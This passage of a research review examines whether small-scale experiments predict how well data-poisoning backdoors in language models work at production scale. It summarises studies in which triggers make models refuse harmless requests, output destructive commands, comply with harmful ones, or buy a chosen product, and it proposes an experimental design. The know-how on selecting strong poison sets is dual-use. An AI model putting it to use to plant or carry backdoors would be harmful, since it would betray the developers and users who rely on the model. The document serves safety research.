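At best, a small experiment would predict the attack success rate in production. A less ambitious goal is to predict how attacks or defences would rank there. The least demanding goal is to predict the direction of a trend, such as whether more clean refusals would weaken the backdoor.

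The success rate is the hardest to predict because almost every recipe choice affects it. As a simple model, suppose

ASR = σ(a + s)

where σ is the function from the DPO formula, a is the attack's strength in the small test, and s is the combined effect of everything that differs in production. Take two attacks with success rates of 90% and 50% in the small test. If s is −2, their rates in production would be 55% and 12%. The small test got both figures badly wrong, but it still identified the stronger attack. Researchers don't need to know s to rank the attacks, as long as it is the same for all of them.

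A small experiment can rank attacks incorrectly when the training recipe affects them differently. After SFT, Sanderson and colleagues' harmful-compliance backdoor was much stronger than the command backdoor planted in pretraining, but clean preference tuning almost eliminated the harmful-compliance backdoor and barely affected the command backdoor. The comparison is loose because the models and clean training stages differ, but a researcher who stopped after SFT would have judged the wrong backdoor more dangerous.

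Predicting a trend is easier still, because only its direction has to carry over. Even that can fail, as it did for Gemma 2 in the size comparison by Bowen and colleagues.

### The same attacks at two scales

The most direct test of whether small runs predict larger ones is *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026), which used LoRA to plant three backdoors in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model refuse harmless requests, answer with a destructive computer command, or agree to harmful requests.

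Their small runs had 2 to 5 poisoned examples and 100 or 200 clean ones, and trained for 50 epochs in about three minutes on one GPU. Their larger runs had 5 or 9 poisoned examples and 900 to 1,000 clean ones, and trained for 100 epochs in about 40 minutes. They trained a predictor on roughly 1,500 small runs to estimate how strong an attack a set of poisoned examples will produce. They used it to pick about ten sets for the larger runs and kept the strongest.

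| Backdoor | Small runs, random sets (average) | Small runs, best picked set | Larger runs, random sets (average) | Larger runs, best picked set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 4% | 72% | 20% | 80% |
| Destructive command | 39% | 92% | 29% | 69% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 28% | 67% | 34% | 58% |

The picked sets beat the random ones by a wide margin at both scales. For the larger runs, a fairer comparison is with the best of ten random sets, which averaged 34% across the three backdoors, against 69% for the picked sets. Using the same GPU time for 120 larger runs on random sets would have raised the random figure only to 52%. The three-minute runs therefore helped predict the results of the 40-minute ones.

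It is hard to judge how well the small runs predict the larger ones, because Muhamed and colleagues don't report a correlation between each set's results at the two scales. The sets the predictor ranked highest did better than chance, but this doesn't show that it would rank the remaining sets correctly. Neither the success rates nor the order of the three backdoors carried over to the larger runs. Random sets worked best for the destructive command in the small runs and for harmful compliance in the larger ones. The number of poisoned examples also changed between scales, so more clean data and longer training may not be the only reasons for these differences.

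The larger runs were also small. They had about as much clean data as AutoBackdoor's, and 100 epochs is further from production than the single epoch Souly and colleagues used. The result is evidence about a fivefold to tenfold increase in clean data, but not about an increase from 1,000 examples to two million.

The team did report correlations for two other shortcuts. In one experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a shopping agent buy a particular expensive product. Checking only the agent's first reply cut testing time from seven minutes to about one, though it didn't shorten training. Across more than 50 trained models, the results had a correlation of about 0.97 with those from complete shopping sessions.

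The other shortcut avoids most of the training by estimating each example's effect from the model's gradients. Muhamed and colleagues compared one popular estimate with the real effect of training on each example alone. The rank correlation was 0.52 for refusals, 0.23 for the command and −0.17 for harmful compliance, so for the last backdoor, examples with higher estimates tended to have slightly smaller effects. Small training runs seem to be a better guide than gradient estimates.

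### When a cheap setting gives the wrong answer

Muhamed and colleagues used the whole dataset in every gradient step so that repeating a run would give the same result. This changed the answer to one of the main questions about poisoning, whether adding clean data stops an attack. With full-dataset steps, doubling the clean data cut the attack success rate to 0% for all three backdoors. With ordinary batches of 32 examples, the attacks partly survived the same doubling, and the success rate reached 71% in some runs.

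They attribute the difference to the noise in small batches. The earlier arithmetic for η/B suggests another reason. If every step uses all N examples, each poisoned example gets a weight of 1/N, and the number of steps doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Doubling the clean data therefore roughly halves the total push from the poison. With a fixed batch size, the added data also adds steps, which cancel this dilution.

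Someone who ran only the whole-dataset version would have concluded that a little more clean data stops the attack. Production training uses batches that are a tiny fraction of the data, so the second version is the better guide. A small test can get even the direction of a trend wrong if its training procedure differs in kind from the one used in production.

### What a random choice of poison misses

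Most poisoning experiments draw their poisoned examples at random from a larger pool. Muhamed and colleagues kept the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which poisoned examples they used. The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

The shopping agent's results varied widely with the choice of poisoned sessions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 200 clean shopping sessions and two poisoned ones, repeating this with 750 random pairs of poisoned sessions. The average success rate was 8.5% and the median was 0%, but one pair in twenty exceeded 66% and the best reached 84%. A pair picked with the help of a predictor reached 91%.

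Suppose a researcher had tested this attack with five random pairs and reported the median, as is common. One pair in ten had a success rate above 27%, so the median would have had less than a 1% chance of exceeding 27%. The chance that at least one of the five would exceed 66% is about 23%. The researcher would probably have reported that two poisoned examples don't work, which is true of most pairs but badly wrong for a few.

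The same happened with a far larger model. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token, through a commercial service that did not expose the weights. When two of the 202 training examples were poisoned, random pairs averaged a 16% success rate, the best of 200 reached 46%, and a picked pair reached 72%.

A small test's recipe tends to overstate what a typical set of poisoned examples would do in production, while its random choice of examples understates what the best set could do with the same recipe. These errors don't cancel, because they concern different quantities.

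An attacker would struggle to find the best set in practice. Muhamed and colleagues ran hundreds of trials on the victim model with its own clean data, and a contractor has neither the model nor the data. The advantage of sets picked for Llama 3 8B carried over unreliably when they trained nine other models on them. The best of ten picked sets beat the best of ten random ones on six models for two of the backdoors, but on only four for the third.

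The spread should also narrow as the number of poisoned examples grows, since two random sets of 100 have more in common than two random pairs. Muhamed and colleagues used at most 12 poisoned examples and chose counts near the point where each attack begins to work, which is where the choice of examples matters most. Nobody seems to have measured the spread at 50 to 250 examples, where many of the SFT attacks described earlier succeed.

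### Other tests repeated across scales

Draganov and colleagues repeated their trigger-free attack with 30 different targets, all public figures, on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. Each target had its own dataset of 10,000 examples. Most of the datasets shifted the model towards their target at every size, and the share was largest at 27 billion. The strength of the shift varied unpredictably between targets, so an experiment with only one could have found almost any strength, although the direction was fairly consistent across the 30.

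Two other studies agree on direction. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on particular tasks, ran the same 16 attack configurations on every model and found no model family or size immune. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which attacks models that reason before answering, varied one setting at a time. The attack's success rate rose with model size, number of epochs and poison rate, in line with most of the earlier results.

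Poison prepared on a model of one size can also work on another. *Winter Soldier* tested poison optimised using models of three sizes on a model with 135 million weights. The p-value for the hypothesis that this model had not learned the secret response was about 8 × 10⁻⁴ when the poison came from a model of the same size, and about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ when it came from one with 1.4 billion weights. Researchers who can prepare attacks only on small models may therefore underestimate how strong the attacks can be.

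*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared how changes in the training data affect the predictions of small and large models. The effects were very similar for models up to 175 times smaller, even when the small model did no better than guessing, but models 370 times smaller tended to be poor predictors of the effects on the large model. This is encouraging, since a model with 7 billion weights is about 140 times smaller than one with a trillion. However, the study concerns changes to the whole data distribution, and a few dozen examples with a rare trigger may not behave in the same way.

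### A design that should carry over better

These results, and the biases described in earlier sections, suggest some changes that would make small experiments more informative:

- **Fix the poison count and vary the clean data a hundredfold.** This separates the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share. The clean data should be a varied mixture that includes refusals.
- **Use at least three model sizes from one family.** Two sizes always give a direction, even when the difference is noise. A third can show whether the trend continues.
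- **Train for one epoch at a production-style learning rate and an ordinary batch size.** OLMo 3's published rates for SFT and DPO are reasonable reference points.
- **Measure the ASR after every later stage.** The tests should include prompts without the trigger and a control model trained without poison.
- **Draw several poison sets and report the spread.** The median alone hides the rare strong sets.
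- **Report counts with their denominators.** "50 of 100,050 SFT examples, one epoch" lets a reader work out the rate and the exposures, while "0.05%" doesn't.

Souly and colleagues observe that earlier post-training studies often report the ratio of poisoned examples instead of the number. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also records the amount of poison in each published attack as a percentage.

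### A worked example

Suppose a university group wants to know whether a backdoor planted by a contractor in a developer's SFT data could survive later training. The target behaviour should be harmless and unrelated to refusals, such as ending an answer with a fixed sentence. The group starts from base models with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters and adds 50 or 200 poisoned examples to 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

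Each combination of model and dataset size has 11 SFT runs: five with different random sets of 50 poisoned examples, five with different sets of 200, and one control without poison. With three models and three dataset sizes, that makes 99 runs. Each trained model is tested on 500 prompts, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points on a 50% success rate, compared with seven for the 50 prompts that some small tests use.

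To find out whether the sets rank similarly at both scales, the group trains the 8B model on 25 more sets of 50 examples, once with 1,000 clean examples and once with 100,000. With the original five, this makes 30 sets tested at both scales, from which the group computes the rank correlation that Muhamed and colleagues didn't report. Thirty draws also have a 96% chance of including at least one set from the strongest tenth, compared with 41% for five.

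The 33 models trained on 100,000 clean examples then go through DPO on 150,000 varied pairs, as in OLMo 3. The 11 middle-sized models continue to a short stage of task-reward RL.

| Step | Training runs | Rough GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, all combinations | 99 | 50 |
| SFT, 25 extra poison sets at two scales | 50 | 20 |
| DPO after the largest SFT runs | 33 | 130 |
| RL on the 8B models | 11 | 400 to 800 |
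| **Total** | **193** | **600 to 1,000** |

The SFT and DPO estimates are extrapolated from the larger runs of Muhamed and colleagues, which processed about 91,000 short examples in 40 minutes, and assume that compute grows in proportion to model size. The RL estimate comes from the command-line agents, whose GRPO stage took 32 to 36 GPU-hours on models no larger than 4 billion weights. These estimates exclude testing the models, which took more than twice as long as training in the small runs of Muhamed and colleagues.

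These estimates also assume LoRA and short answers. With answers ten times as long, SFT and DPO alone would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, and full fine-tuning would add more. That is still less than the 5,000 to 8,000 GPU-hours used for the experiments in *Pick Your Poison*. The size comparison by Bowen and colleagues covered 360 combinations of model, poison rate and dataset, each taking three to nine hours.

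A well-funded academic group could therefore afford the SFT and DPO steps at all three sizes. It could also afford RL at one size, but only for a few hundred tasks, far fewer than in OLMo 3's recipe. A group with less money could replace the 32B model, which accounts for about three-quarters of the SFT and DPO cost, with a smaller one. It would learn less about how results change with model size but could still compare the effects of count and share.

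The group cannot run the experiment at full production scale. One SFT run of OLMo 3's 32B model took about 9,200 GPU-hours, roughly ten times what the whole design requires. Even the largest datasets here have less than a twentieth as many examples as OLMo 3's SFT set. A large run would make more sense as a check on the group's prediction. The group would first publish its predicted success rate, and a developer with enough compute would then train one model with the same harmless poison and report whether the prediction held.
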